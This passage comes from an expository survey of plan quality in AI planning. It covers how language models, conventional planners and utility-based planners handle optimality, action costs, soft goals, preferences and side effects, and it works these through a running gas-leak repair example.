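actions. Moving a covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does placing each goal block except the bottom one. In the smallest task of one family, the goal is to put one block on another. Seven blocks cover the first and three cover the second, so the shortest plan has 2 · 10 + 2 · 1 = 22 actions.

Bohnet and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro with LAMA and with A* using the LM-Cut heuristic. The prompt asked for a correct plan, not a short one, but its single worked example was optimal. The paper's abstract says that language models track the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". The detailed results in its appendix are more mixed:

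| Family | Tasks | Gemini: valid | Gemini: optimal | LAMA: valid | LAMA: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks, heights and goal blocks all increase | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| One goal block, ever taller stacks | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| One goal block in each of ever more stacks | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Two goal blocks in each stack, interleaved | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

In the first two families, every valid plan from Gemini was optimal, including one with 619 actions, though the model failed on more than half the tasks. In the third family, five of Gemini's 14 valid plans were longer than necessary, one of them by 70 per cent. This contradicts the paper's statement that the model's valid plans are always optimal.

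The text also gives a success rate of about 58 per cent for the last two families, whereas the appendix implies 33 and 36 per cent. Its figures for optimality, 21 and 10 per cent of all tasks, match the appendix. Over all four families, Gemini produced valid plans for 61 of 174 tasks, and 43 of those plans were optimal. The overall success rate is not very informative by itself, because the researchers kept making the tasks larger until the model failed.

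Gemini also solved all 24 tasks that LAMA solved. Gemini's plan was shorter on nine of them, LAMA's was shorter on two, and the plans were equally long on the other 13. But LAMA had only 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in the competitions and in Corrêa and colleagues' study. Since LAMA spends any remaining time improving its first plan, the short limit probably led to worse plans as well as fewer solved tasks. A* with LM-Cut solved only the smallest of the single-goal tasks within the limit. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini can beat these planners when they have a minute per task, but not how they would do with more time.

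When each goal block is in its own stack, the obvious procedure of uncovering every goal block and then stacking them in order is optimal. A model that follows it without mistakes never has to compare two plans. Gemini generated about 47 reasoning tokens, the pieces of text it produces before answering, for each action in the shortest plan, however large the task, as one would expect if it followed this procedure one block at a time.

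In the interleaved family, the shortest plan sometimes moves a goal block straight onto the new tower, so the obvious procedure of putting it on the table first is still valid but not always optimal. Only five of Gemini's 18 valid plans were optimal, and most of the others were 25 to 35 per cent longer than optimal. At eight stacks, for example, LAMA found the optimal plan of 84 actions, while Gemini's plan had 110. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model resorted to a less efficient way of clearing the stacks.

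### Selecting for short plans

A model can also write a program that does the planning. Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026), in *GenePlan*, used GPT-4o to write Python programs that each solve any task in a given domain, and then selected the programs whose plans were shortest:

1. The model receives the domain description and some earlier programs with their scores. The prompt asks for a program that solves tasks "with the fewest possible actions".
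2. The model combines and modifies the earlier programs to produce a new one.
3. The new program plans for five to ten training tasks. A validator checks the plans, and the program's score is their average length, with a large penalty for each failure.
4. After every ten new programs, only the ten best of old and new survive. The process runs for ten such generations.

Murray and colleagues tested the best program for each domain on 30 new tasks. They used the competition score and took the shortest plan found by any method as the standard. Their baselines included LAMA as well as an optimal planner, and GPT-4o writing a program by step-by-step reasoning without the evolutionary process.

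| Domain | GenePlan | LAMA, 30 minutes | GPT-4o without evolution | Cost of GenePlan's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing by weight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $1.26 |
| Hiking | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.55 | $1.67 |
| Ferries | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | $1.62 |
| Two-handed robot | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $2.02 |
| Lifts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.00 | $2.25 |
| Research projects | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.11 | $2.81 |
| Trading | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 | $1.83 |
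| Newspaper delivery | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.75 | $1.11 |

GenePlan scored 0.91 on average, LAMA 0.93 and GPT-4o without evolution 0.64. The 0.91 is the paper's figure, but the scores in its table average 0.92. The optimal planner averaged only 0.42 because it often ran out of time and scored 0.

In the research domain, GPT-4o's program without evolution produced valid plans for all 30 tasks, but its score of 0.11 means that they were roughly nine times as long as the best ones. In another experiment, Murray and colleagues kept the evolutionary process but gave every program the same score. The resulting program still solved every research task, but its plans were even less efficient, and its measured score fell to 0.06. Much of GenePlan's efficiency therefore comes from the surrounding software, which measures the plans and discards the programs that produce long ones.

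GenePlan took about 11 minutes on average to write a program, which then solved each new task in about half a second. Its total time fell below LAMA's after 2 to 355 tasks, depending on the domain. GenePlan failed completely when the researchers replaced the names in the domain with generic ones such as "action1". It also failed on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which a wrong push can make the goal unreachable, so no simple strategy works for every task.

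GenePlan counts actions and ignores their costs. In the gas leak example, a program that always evacuated the building would score the same as one that asked the occupants to step outside, because plans A and C both have three actions. Scoring plans by cost instead of length would be a small change, but somebody would have to supply the costs.

### Knowing that a plan is the shortest

A model can write an optimal plan without having grounds for calling it optimal. In the Blocksworld study, those grounds came from the researchers' formula. The published summary of Gemini's reasoning on the 22-action task includes a check that the plan is "optimized" and then the remark that no other interactions are possible. The remark happens to be correct for that task, but it falls far short of the kind of proof that Dold and colleagues want planners to supply. Corrêa and colleagues know of no method that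 guarantees optimal plans using a language model alone, and they write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning.

The proof that any plan for the gas leak costs at least 9 relied on landmarks, which are things every plan must do. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify landmarks, along with seven other planning skills. It used open models with at most 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about single steps, such as whether an action is applicable and what state it leads to. Neither helped much with questions about landmarks or about which states are reachable.

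A model that is good at single steps can check that a plan is valid, but it needs more than that skill to check that the plan is optimal, so it might learn to write valid plans before it learns to recognise optimal ones. But the evidence is indirect, because Huang and colleagues did not ask the models to prove that a plan was shortest, and larger models may behave differently. A model could also write a proof for a separate program to check, so nobody would have to trust the model's judgement.

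### Choosing among tools with stated prices

Many language models now work as agents, calling tools such as search engines and booking systems and using the results to decide what to do next. If each call has a price, choosing which calls to make is a planning problem with action costs.

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) built such a problem around travel planning in *CostBench*. An agent had to complete a fixed series of steps, such as finding a hotel that matched a user's wishes. It could pay for a separate tool at each step or for combined tools that covered several steps. A combined tool cost as much as its parts, plus or minus a random amount, so the agent had to add up prices to find the cheapest sequence. If there is a combined tool for every run of consecutive steps except the full series, there are 15 possible tool sequences for five steps and 127 for eight.

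| Model | Correct answer, 5 steps | Cheapest sequence, 5 steps | Correct answer, 8 steps | Cheapest sequence, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 91.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% | 91.1% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.6% | 59.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.6% | 33.6% | 88.8% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 13.7% | not reported | not reported |

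All five models gave the correct answer about equally often, but they differed enormously in how often they found the cheapest way to reach it. Models that wrote out more of the possible tool sequences before choosing found the cheapest one more often, but every model wrote out a smaller share of them as the tasks grew longer. A sequence that costs even slightly more than the cheapest counts as a miss. Some of the misses may have wasted very little, since the models did better when the price of a combined tool differed more from the total price of its parts.

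In some runs, prices changed partway through without an announcement. GPT-5's rate of finding the cheapest sequence fell by about 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence only 34.9 per cent of the time. Price changes hurt performance more than banning a tool did, even though a ban altered the cheapest sequence more. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to notice price changes itself, whereas it was told about bans.

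The cheapest sequence in CostBench always leads to the same result as the others. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that an agent will fail if it uses only the cheaper tools. It gave agents 304 tasks, mostly questions, with a budget and a price list: 18 units for a local search, 70 for a web search and 260 for a deep research tool. A local search was enough for some questions, but others required deep research. An agent succeeded if it answered correctly, consulted the evidence and stayed within budget. Claude Sonnet succeeded on 24.0 per cent of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17.4 per cent and GPT-5.4 on 3.9 per cent.

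Gemini exceeded the budget on 99 per cent of the questions that a cheap search could answer, while GPT-5.4 spent little but often gave up. On one question, about a song on a 1977 album, GPT-5.4 had a budget of 480 and could have found the answer for about 322. It spent 228 on local and web searches and then declined to answer.

Larger budgets did not correct these errors. Wu, Gong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 at three budgets on 115 questions that required the deep research tool. It used the tool for none of them when the budget was too small, one when it was sufficient and three when it was generous. When Gemini was given more money for questions that did not require the tool, its use of the tool rose from 1.4 to 19.4 per cent.

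A single success rate can hide such one-sidedness. One scripted program always bought deep research, and the testers gave it the correct answer each time. It succeeded on 76 per cent of all tasks but only 12 per cent of those that called for restraint. A repair crew that evacuated the building for every leak would also have a high success rate if most of its leaks required an evacuation.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, found a similar problem with GPT-5.5. On 500 requests to describe people, places and other things, the model scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it could choose whether to search. Given the choice, it searched in 32 per cent of cases. Searching only where this improved the answer would have raised the score to 0.94, with searches in 39 per cent of cases. The model therefore searched nearly as often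 as the ideal, but often for the wrong requests. This ideal is a somewhat unfair standard, because it relies on knowing which answer turned out better.

### Costs that nobody states

People who give an agent a task usually leave most of its costs unstated, including their own time. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) compares 16 computer-use agents against manually constructed solutions to the same 369 tasks, and reports that the leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. The tasks in *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) are much smaller, such as setting a filter in a table, and took a person 2.7 steps on average. Gemini 3 Flash completed 95 per cent of them within 20 steps in its best configuration, but even the fastest agent took 3.7 times as long as the person. Some of the delay comes from trouble with sliders and drag-and-drop lists, so these figures do not isolate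 how much weight an agent gives to the user's time.

Other studies test more directly whether agents apply what they know about costs. *AllocBench* (2026) studies agents that can build a reusable tool, such as a script, which takes effort to build but saves effort on each similar task later. Leading models could divide up a limited budget in an abstract problem, but not when deciding which tools to build. Training them on the abstract problem did not reliably help. Wu, Lee and colleagues found that models often exceeded an explicit limit on tool calls and failed to keep track of an implicit one.

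Language models may have one advantage over conventional planners. If the modeller leaves all the costs out of the gas-leak task, a conventional planner has no reason to prefer plan A to plan C. A language model can draw on what people have written about evacuations, and may choose to ask the occupants to step outside even though the task assigns no costs. To test this, researchers would need tasks in which a burdensome plan is no longer than a considerate one and the description omits the burden. They could then obscure the names of the actions and see whether the preference for the considerate plan disappears. Corrêa and colleagues obscured names in this way, but they examined the plans' validity and length, not the burdens they would impose.

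## What else should count towards the quality of a plan?

Minimum-cost planning treats the goal as mandatory and compares plans only by the resources they use. It cannot represent that a late repair is worth less than a prompt one, or that a repair may cost more than it is worth. A utility function can represent both, and researchers began to build planners around utility functions in the 1970s.

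### Early planners with utility functions

Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, argued that a choice between plans is often already numerical, since people look for the cheapest, fastest or strongest option. They also valued utility functions for "comparing the incomparable". Flying, for example, is faster and safer than driving, but it costs more and is more prone to delay. A program that makes such comparisons by rules needs a rule for every combination of goals and circumstances, so adding trains may require extensive reprogramming. With a utility function, the programmer only has to supply the figures for trains.

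Their example is a hungry monkey in a room where bananas hang from the ceiling. The monkey must walk to a box, push it under the bananas, climb it and eat. Sproull (1977), in *Strategy Construction using a Synthesis of Heuristic and Decision-Theoretic Methods*, sets the value of eating at 200. Walking costs 1 per unit of distance and pushing a box costs 10. The room has four boxes:

| Box | Walking | Pushing | Climbing and eating | Utility of the plan |
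|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 117 | 25 | 200 − 145 = 55 |
| 2 | 13 | 36 | 25 | 200 − 74 = 126 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 25 | 200 − 95 = 105 |
| 4 | 13 | 81 | 25 | 200 − 119 = 81 |

Ranking these plans by cost would give the same order, because each earns the same 200. The utility function matters when the monkey has another option, such as the one Sproull calls "don't bother trying to eat". If that option were worth 130, the monkey should choose it over trying to get the bananas.

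Utility can also reflect the risk of failure. Suppose each box has an 80 per cent chance of being wooden and otherwise collapses under the monkey, and that giving up is worth 0. The plan for box 2 then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 126 − 0.2 × 69 = 87. Sproull also calculates an upper limit for each of the other boxes, assuming that a collapse does no damage and leaves an equally good plan available. The highest is 82, for box 3, so the planner can drop the other three boxes as first choices without working out what to do if one collapses.

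Sproull applied the same ideas to PEGASUS, a program that planned journeys such as one from Palo Alto in California to Rochester in New York State. It scored an itinerary by

U = constant − C₁ · time − C₂ · money − C₃ · stress − C₄ · miscellaneous.

Stress includes running for a connection or waiting in an unpleasant place. The miscellaneous term includes departures at unwelcome times. A traveller who asks to leave after 6:00 may consider 5:58 only slightly worse, so PEGASUS penalizes an early departure instead of ruling it out.

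The coefficients work as exchange rates. In one run, a dollar counted as 1 and a minute as 0.33, so the traveller would pay a dollar to save about three minutes. When Sproull lowered the figure for a minute to 0.05, the utility of the same itinerary rose from 661 to 772 because the hours it took counted for less.

PEGASUS also used the function to decide which itineraries deserved further planning. It first compared only the means of transport, calculating the highest possible utility of each: 774 for air travel, −592 for a rental car and −29,620 for walking. It then added detail to the air journey, which could lower this upper limit but never raise it. Choosing a route through San Jose and Chicago reduced it to 701, choosing flights to 688, and adding a taxi to the airport to 682. Allowing for missed connections and bad weather gave an expected utility of 651. A rental car could reach at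 most −592, so PEGASUS did not need to plan the drive in detail.

To calculate an upper limit, PEGASUS took the shortest time, the lowest fare and the least stress available for each leg, even if no single service offered all of these. This method works for any utility function that never rises when a journey takes longer, costs more or causes more stress, so it does not require a weighted sum.

### Deadlines and partial success

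In place of a two-valued utility function, Haddawy and Hanks proposed their weighted sum of goals and resources, in which a plan can also achieve a goal partly or late. For a goal with a deadline, they use

U_G(c) = Σ kₜ · u(aₜ),

where the sum runs over points in time. Here aₜ is what the plan delivers at time t, u is the value of that amount, and kₜ is the weight given to time t. The weights fall after the deadline and reach zero at a horizon, beyond which success is worth nothing.

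In one example, a truck must deliver tomatoes to a warehouse within 240 minutes, and deliveries lose value steadily until minute 280. The first plan has a 50 per cent chance of delivering two tons at the deadline and a 50 per cent chance of delivering one ton at the deadline and another a minute later. The second has a 40 per cent chance of delivering two tons at the deadline and a 60 per cent chance of delivering them a minute later. The plans score 39.75/41 and 39.4/41, so the first is slightly better. Both are certain to deliver two tons by minute 280, so a goal of doing that could not distinguish them.

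If a goal is not a quantity, the modeller can list the possible results and give each a value. For the goal of having a block on top of a red block, Haddawy and Hanks assign 1 to full success, 0.7 to having the block on one of another colour, and 0 to anything else. Similarly, a gas company could assign 1 to a stopped leak and 0.6 to one the crew has reduced to a trickle.

The goals in the weighted sum may interfere with each other. Haddawy and Hanks describe a truck that should be at a depot by noon and should also be clean, when the only road there is muddy. Perhaps no plan achieves both. But the sum requires only that the value of achieving one goal not depend on whether the others are achieved, and a clean truck can be worth the same whether or not it arrives on time.

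PYRRHUS, the planner that Williamson and Hanks presented in *Utility-Directed Planning*, uses a restricted form of this model without uncertainty. With a single goal, and with all resources expressed as costs, a plan's utility is

U(π) = v · d(t) − c(π),

where v is the value of the goal and t is the time at which the plan achieves it. The function d is 1 until the deadline and declines afterwards.

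PYRRHUS builds a plan by adding actions to an incomplete one. For each incomplete plan it calculates an upper limit on utility, assuming that the rest of the plan will achieve the goal as early as possible and use as little as possible. If that limit is below the utility of a plan it has already found, PYRRHUS discards the incomplete plan. Suppose stopping the gas leak is worth 50 and has no deadline. A simple version of the method, which works backwards from the goal and counts only the actions chosen so far, gives these limits:

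| Actions chosen so far | Upper limit on utility |
|---|---|
| Fix the valve | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Ask the occupants out, fix the valve | 50 − 5 = 45 |
| Drive from D to B, ask the occupants out, fix the valve | 50 − 9 = 41 |
| Drive from C to B, ask the occupants out, fix the valve | 50 − 11 = 39 |
| Evacuate the building, fix the valve | 50 − 63 = −13 |

The third row is plan A, which is complete. Once the planner has found it, the last two rows are no longer worth pursuing, so the planner never has to work out how the crew would get to location C or reach the building for an evacuation.

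A deadline can make the limits more useful. Suppose the repair is worth half as much after noon, and only the direct road gets the crew there by noon. The limit for the detour then falls from 39 to 14 (25 − 11).

Williamson and Hanks tested PYRRHUS on 13 cargo-delivery problems with various deadlines and costs. According to Haddawy and Hanks, when the deadline was so early that every plan missed it, finding the best plan was much easier than finding any plan that met the goal in the ordinary sense. It was harder when the deadline was so late that every reasonable plan met it. This is probably because, with an early deadline, every delay lowers the upper limit, so the planner can discard slow plans sooner. Rules for finding a plan quickly also helped PYRRHUS more than they helped an ordinary planner, because PYRRHUS could reject other plans by comparing them with a good plan found early.

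A second planner, DRIPS, handles uncertain actions. It groups similar actions and calculates a range of expected utility for the whole group, so it can reject many plans at once. In a version of the tomato problem with a choice of roads and trucks, DRIPS evaluated 12 of 41 possible plans. In a medical problem with more than 6,000 plans, it avoided evaluating 89 per cent of them.

### Soft goals and net benefit

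A simpler model drops the deadlines and keeps the option of leaving a goal unachieved. Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008), in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, give each goal g a value u(g) and treat every goal as soft, meaning that a plan is valid whether or not it achieves the goal. The planner maximises net benefit:

NB(π) = Σ u(g) − Σ c(a),

where the first sum covers the goals that hold at the end of plan π and the second covers its actions. If stopping the leak is worth 50, the plans compare as follows:

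| Plan | Value achieved | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ask the occupants out) | 50 | 9 | 41 |
| B (take the detour) | 50 | 16 | 34 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (evacuate the building) | 50 | 67 | −17 |
| D (ask, then evacuate) | 50 | 69 | −19 |

If plan C were the only way to stop the leak, the crew should do nothing. A minimum-cost planner would still return plan C, because it must achieve the goal whatever the cost. But the advice to do nothing depends on valuing a stopped leak at 50. If the gas might explode, stopping the leak is surely worth more than 67, and plan C is better than staying at the depot.

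With several goals, the planner must also decide which to pursue. Benton and colleagues give an example in which a truck carries three packages and four customers each want one. Deliveries to customers 1 to 4 are worth 50, 100, 300 and 100. Some planners choose their goals first and then look for the lowest-cost plan that achieves them. Such a planner would find no plan if it chose all four customers, because there are only three packages.

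Costs can also make it unwise to achieve as many goals as possible. Benton and colleagues say the best plan is to serve customers 2, 3 and 4 in that order. By their own figures, though, it is better to serve only customer 4 and then customer 3. This gives up the 100 that customer 2 is worth but saves 170 in driving, a gain of 70. The value of visiting one customer depends on the route to the others, so it is hard to choose goals before planning.

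Their own planner, Sapa^PS, therefore chooses goals during the search. For each state it reaches, it estimates which remaining goals would be worth their cost. Since every goal is soft, the actions leading to any state already form a valid plan. The search can start with the empty plan as its best so far and replace it whenever it finds a better one.

Like Haddawy and Hanks's weighted sum, the formula assumes that each goal's value is independent of the others. Haddawy and Rendell (1990), in *Planning and decision theory*, had criticised an earlier proposal by Wilensky for making this assumption.

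### Turning soft goals into action costs

An ordinary minimum-cost planner can also maximise net benefit if the modeller rewrites the task. Keyder and Geffner described such a translation in 2009. As Coles and Coles explain it, the modeller adds artificial actions that either collect a soft goal or forgo it, and forgoing has a cost. For the gas leak, it could work like this:

1. Replace the soft goal "leak stopped" with a compulsory goal, "leak accounted for".
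2. Add an action "collect", which requires that the leak has stopped, makes "leak accounted for" true and costs 0.
3. Add an action "forgo", which requires that the leak has not stopped, makes "leak accounted for" true and costs 50.
4. Allow these two actions only after all the real actions.

Every plan must now end by collecting or forgoing the goal. Plan A still costs 9 and plan C still costs 67, while staying at the depot costs 50. The minimum-cost planner therefore chooses plan A if it is available and stays at the depot if plan C is the only alternative.

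The same argument works for any number of soft goals. The cost of a translated plan is the cost of its real actions plus the value of each goal it forgoes, so

translated cost = c(π) + Σ u(g) over unachieved goals = Σ u(g) over all goals − NB(π).

The sum over all goals is the same for every plan. The plan with the lowest translated cost therefore has the highest net benefit.

The fourth step prevents a planner from delivering a package, counting the goal as achieved, and then taking the package away to satisfy another customer. Juma, Hsu and McIlraith use similar artificial actions in *Exploiting MaxSAT for Preference-Based Planning*, and avoid this problem by allowing them only in the last step of the plan.

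The translation makes existing minimum-cost planners usable, but it may not be the fastest approach. Benton and colleagues compared two versions of their planner on problems from the 2006 International Planning Competition. The version that kept the goals soft did better than the one that turned them into action costs.

### Preferences about the course of a plan

Soft goals concern only the final state. Plans C and D both end with the leak stopped and the whole building empty, so soft goals can't distinguish between them. But if the crew has to evacuate the building, it may want to get the people nearest the leak out first.

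Version 3 of PDDL can express such a preference. The gas-leak task could include

`(preference flat-first (sometime-before (building-empty) (flat-empty)))`

This means that if the building is ever empty, the flat should have been empty at some earlier point. A plan may violate the preference, but the modeller can attach a penalty in the metric:

`(:metric minimize (+ (total-cost) (* 5 (is-violated flat-first))))`

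The term `is-violated` equals 1 if the plan violates the preference and 0 otherwise. Plan C empties the flat and the rest of the building at the same moment, so it violates the preference and scores 67 + 5 = 72. Plan D empties the flat first and scores 69, so it now ranks above plan C, although its request to the occupants was redundant when only cost counted. Plan A never empties the building, so it satisfies the preference and remains the best at 9.

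Coles and Coles describe how planners track such a preference during the search. Each state records one of three positions for the preference, which starts out satisfied. If the flat becomes empty while the rest of the building is still occupied, the preference moves to a position where it can no longer be violated. If the building becomes empty before that happens, the violation is permanent, and the planner can add the penalty at once.

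The penalties also determine which preferences matter most. In an example from Juma and colleagues, the penalty is 10 for delivering a package at the wrong time and 5 for breaking another preference, so punctuality is twice as important. Their planner handles only preferences about the final state. It translates the task into a logical formula with compulsory clauses for the rules of the domain and weighted optional clauses for the preferences. It then finds the plan with the smallest total penalty for a fixed number of steps. A plan with more steps may satisfy more preferences, so the first plan it finds is not necessarily the best overall.

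### When measures conflict

Time, money and disturbance often pull in different directions. PEGASUS, like the PDDL metrics above, combines its measures in a weighted sum, so someone has to decide how many minutes are worth a pound. Even if every possible set of weights is open to them, a weighted sum can never select some reasonable plans. Suppose there are three ways to get the leak repaired:

| Repair | Minutes | Pounds |
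|---|---|---|
| Emergency contractor | 10 | 100 |
| Local plumber | 60 | 60 |
| Gas company's regular round | 100 | 10 |

Each of these is better than each of the others on one measure and worse on the other. If a minute has weight p and a pound has weight q, both positive, the contractor scores 10p + 100q and the regular round scores 100p + 10q, where lower is better. The average of these two scores is 55p + 55q, so at least one of them is no higher than that. The plumber scores 60p + 60q, which is worse than at least one of the other two whatever the weights.

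A household might still have good reason to choose the plumber. If it needs the repair within 90 minutes and has only 80 pounds, the plumber is its only option. Even without strict limits, people may find each additional minute or pound harder to bear than the last. If the household squares each figure before adding them, the plumber scores 7,200 and each of the others 10,100. The problem therefore comes from adding the measures in direct proportion, which a utility function with a different shape can avoid.

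Strict priority is another way to settle a conflict. The planner compares plans on the most important measure and uses the next one only to break ties. If time comes first, the household calls the contractor, and if money comes first, it waits for the regular round, so neither order selects the plumber. Haddawy and Hanks note that strict priority among parts of a goal can save computation, because a planner can compare two plans on the first part before it considers the rest. But strict priority, like the rule that puts the chance of success first, can require the household to pay any sum to save one minute.

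The planner can also return every undominated plan and let a person choose. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. All three repairs above are undominated. Hiring a handyman who takes 70 minutes and charges 65 pounds would be dominated, because the plumber is faster and cheaper. This approach needs no weights, but the list of plans may be long.

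Coles and Coles use a similar idea inside the search. From any state, a planner can satisfy a few preferences with a short plan or more of them with a longer one. They therefore estimate several pairs for each state, each giving a number of remaining actions and the penalties the plan would still incur. Considering every subset of preferences would give all the undominated pairs, but the number of subsets grows exponentially. Their faster method adds one preference at a time, choosing the one that requires the fewest extra actions or leaves the lowest penalties. When the planner finds a better plan, it accepts only plans with lower penalties from then on and uses the estimates for longer plans.

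### Returning several plans

A person may know things that the model leaves out. In the gas-leak task, plan A costs less than plan B, but someone at the depot may know that the crew has to pick up a spare part at location C. That person would choose plan B if the planner offered it.

Katz, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Some Orders Are Important*, discuss planners that return a set of plans for such cases. A top-k planner returns the k cheapest plans, where the user chooses the number k. A top-quality planner returns every plan whose cost is at most a given limit q:

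{π : π is a plan and c(π) ≤ q}.

The second-cheapest plans for the gas leak are two pointless variations on plan A. In both, the crew asks the occupants twice to leave, either both times before fixing the valve or once before and once after. Each variation costs 11, so a planner that returns the three cheapest plans would return plan A and these two variations, but not plan B.

The two variations contain the same actions in a different order, so an unordered top-quality planner needs to return only one of them. It would still return some plans with a repeated request. If it also removed every plan with a redundant action, a cost limit of 70 would leave a much more useful list, containing only plans A, B and C.

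Ignoring order can also hide a plan that the user wants. Katz and colleagues point out that the model may lack a precondition or an effect, so that only one of two orders works in practice. The user may also have an unstated preference, such as for a planetary rover to take a soil sample before a photograph. Katz and colleagues therefore let the user name the actions whose order matters. The planner treats two plans as equivalent only if they contain the same actions, each the same number of times, and the named actions occur in the same order.

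They tested this on 1,555 tasks, asking for all the optimal plans that differed in this sense. Generating every optimal plan and then filtering the list solved 450 tasks within 30 minutes each. Two methods that skipped equivalent plans during the search each solved 516. In one task, counting equivalent plans as one reduced the list from about four million to eight.

The user must still choose the limit before seeing the plans. With a limit of 20, the list for the gas leak includes the detour but not the evacuation. If a neighbour has reported a smell of gas on the floors above, the crew may need plan C, which appears only if the limit is at least 67.

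## When is the cheapest plan the wrong one?

A minimum-cost planner can recommend a needless evacuation if the modeller leaves a burden out of the costs. In the gas-leak task, evacuating the building costs 60 because that includes the residents' time and trouble. Suppose the gas company counts only its crew's minutes. The drives and the repair cost the same as before, and asking the occupants to leave still costs 2, but evacuating the building now costs only 1, for the minute it takes to press the alarm.

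| Plan | Cost with all burdens | Cost in crew minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A (ask the occupants out) | 9 | 9 |
| B (take the detour) | 16 | 16 |
| C (evacuate the building) | 67 | 8 |
| D (ask, then evacuate) | 69 | 10 |

Plan C now has the lowest cost, so an optimal planner would return it, with a correct proof that no plan costs less than 8. The plan saves the crew one minute but leaves every resident in the street.

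This happens because the charge for the residents' time is zero. The company wouldn't need to value their time accurately to prevent it. If 40 residents each lose 20 minutes, they lose 800 minutes in total, but any charge above 1 would put plan A back in first place.

Route planners for drivers have the same fault. When the main road is congested, the quickest route may run through side streets. A program that minimises driving time keeps sending drivers there until the side streets are congested too. This saves a few drivers a few minutes but leaves many residents living with the traffic. The program can't just ban side streets, because many journeys begin or end on one.

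Driving time also depends on the program's advice. If the program sends everyone down the same quick road, that road becomes slow, so the time it takes is not fixed. The program could spread drivers over several routes, but unless those routes took equally long, drivers sent down the slower ones would have reason to ignore the advice.

### When an evacuation is worth its cost

With all burdens counted, plan C costs 58 more than plan A. That can still be a good bargain if the evacuation prevents something worse. Suppose that asking only the flat's occupants to leave fails 5 per cent of the time, because gas has spread to the neighbouring flats and someone there gets hurt. Call the loss L, in the same unit as the costs, and suppose that an evacuation always prevents it. The expected costs, which weight each outcome by its probability, are

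plan A: 9 + 0.05 · L
plan C: 67.

Plan C has the lower expected cost if 0.05 · L is more than 58, which means that L must exceed 1,160. The threshold depends heavily on the chance of failure:

| Chance that asking fails | Loss above which plan C is better |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5,800 |
| 5% | 1,160 |
| 20% | 290 |
| 50% | 116 |

If the only danger is a ruined carpet worth 200, evacuating at a 5 per cent risk is an unnecessary precaution, because it costs 58 more to avoid an expected loss of 10. If someone could die, evacuating is probably reasonable. At a 5 per cent risk, the company would evacuate 20 buildings for each injury it prevents, so evacuating is justified if one injury is worse than 20 evacuations. If a neighbour reports smelling gas upstairs, the risk might rise to 50 per cent, and a much smaller loss would then justify evacuating.

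In 19 cases out of 20, the crew would find afterwards that it hadn't needed to evacuate the neighbours. That doesn't make the evacuation a mistake, because the crew had to decide before it knew whether evacuation was necessary.

A cheaper precaution may make the evacuation unnecessary even when L is large. Suppose the crew can measure the gas in the stairwell at a cost of 5 and learn for certain whether it has spread. The crew then evacuates the building only if it has. The expected cost is

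4 + 5 + 0.95 · (2 + 3) + 0.05 · (60 + 3) = 16.9.

This is far below 67, so evacuating immediately is no longer the best choice for any L. Measuring first is better than just asking the occupants to leave when L is above 158. The calculation assumes that the detector is reliable and that the gas won't ignite while the crew is measuring. If either assumption is wrong, immediate evacuation may be the best choice.

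The planner that counted only the crew's minutes would evacuate the building whether L was 0 or 5,000. With a large L, that plan would be reasonable, but the planner would have chosen it without taking the danger into account.

### Charging for every change

Because a modeller can't list every burden in advance, some researchers have proposed a general penalty for changing the world. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change to the state that a plan causes but the goal did not prescribe. Its simplest method compares the final state with the initial one and looks for the plan with the fewest side effects.

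Plan A has three side effects: the crew is no longer at the depot, it is at building B, and the flat is empty. The stopped leak doesn't count, because the goal asked for it. Plan C has a fourth side effect, the empty building, so the method rejects it however little time the alarm takes. But the method ranks plans A and B equally, because they end in the same state and it ignores action costs.

Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, combine the two measures:

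score(π) = c(π) + ω · |I Δ sₙ|.

I Δ sₙ is the set of facts that hold in only one of the initial and final states, and the weight ω is the penalty for each changed fact. Counting the stopped leak, plan A changes four facts and plan C changes five. In crew minutes, plan A scores 9 + 4ω and plan C scores 8 + 5ω, so plan A is better when ω is more than 1.

That threshold depends on how the modeller describes the building. If the model had a separate fact for each of 30 flats, plan C would change 33 facts and any ω above 1/29 would favour plan A. If the model had no fact about the other flats, plans A and C would end in the same state, and no value of ω would favour plan A. Klassen and colleagues point out that people usually design planning models by hand for specific tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects. A penalty on change therefore covers burdens that the action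 costs leave out, but only if somebody included those burdens in the model.

Comparing the first and last states also misses temporary burdens. Suppose the model has an "all clear" action that lets everyone return after the repair. The final state is then the same whether the crew evacuated the building or only asked the occupants to leave, so the comparison doesn't count an hour spent in the street.

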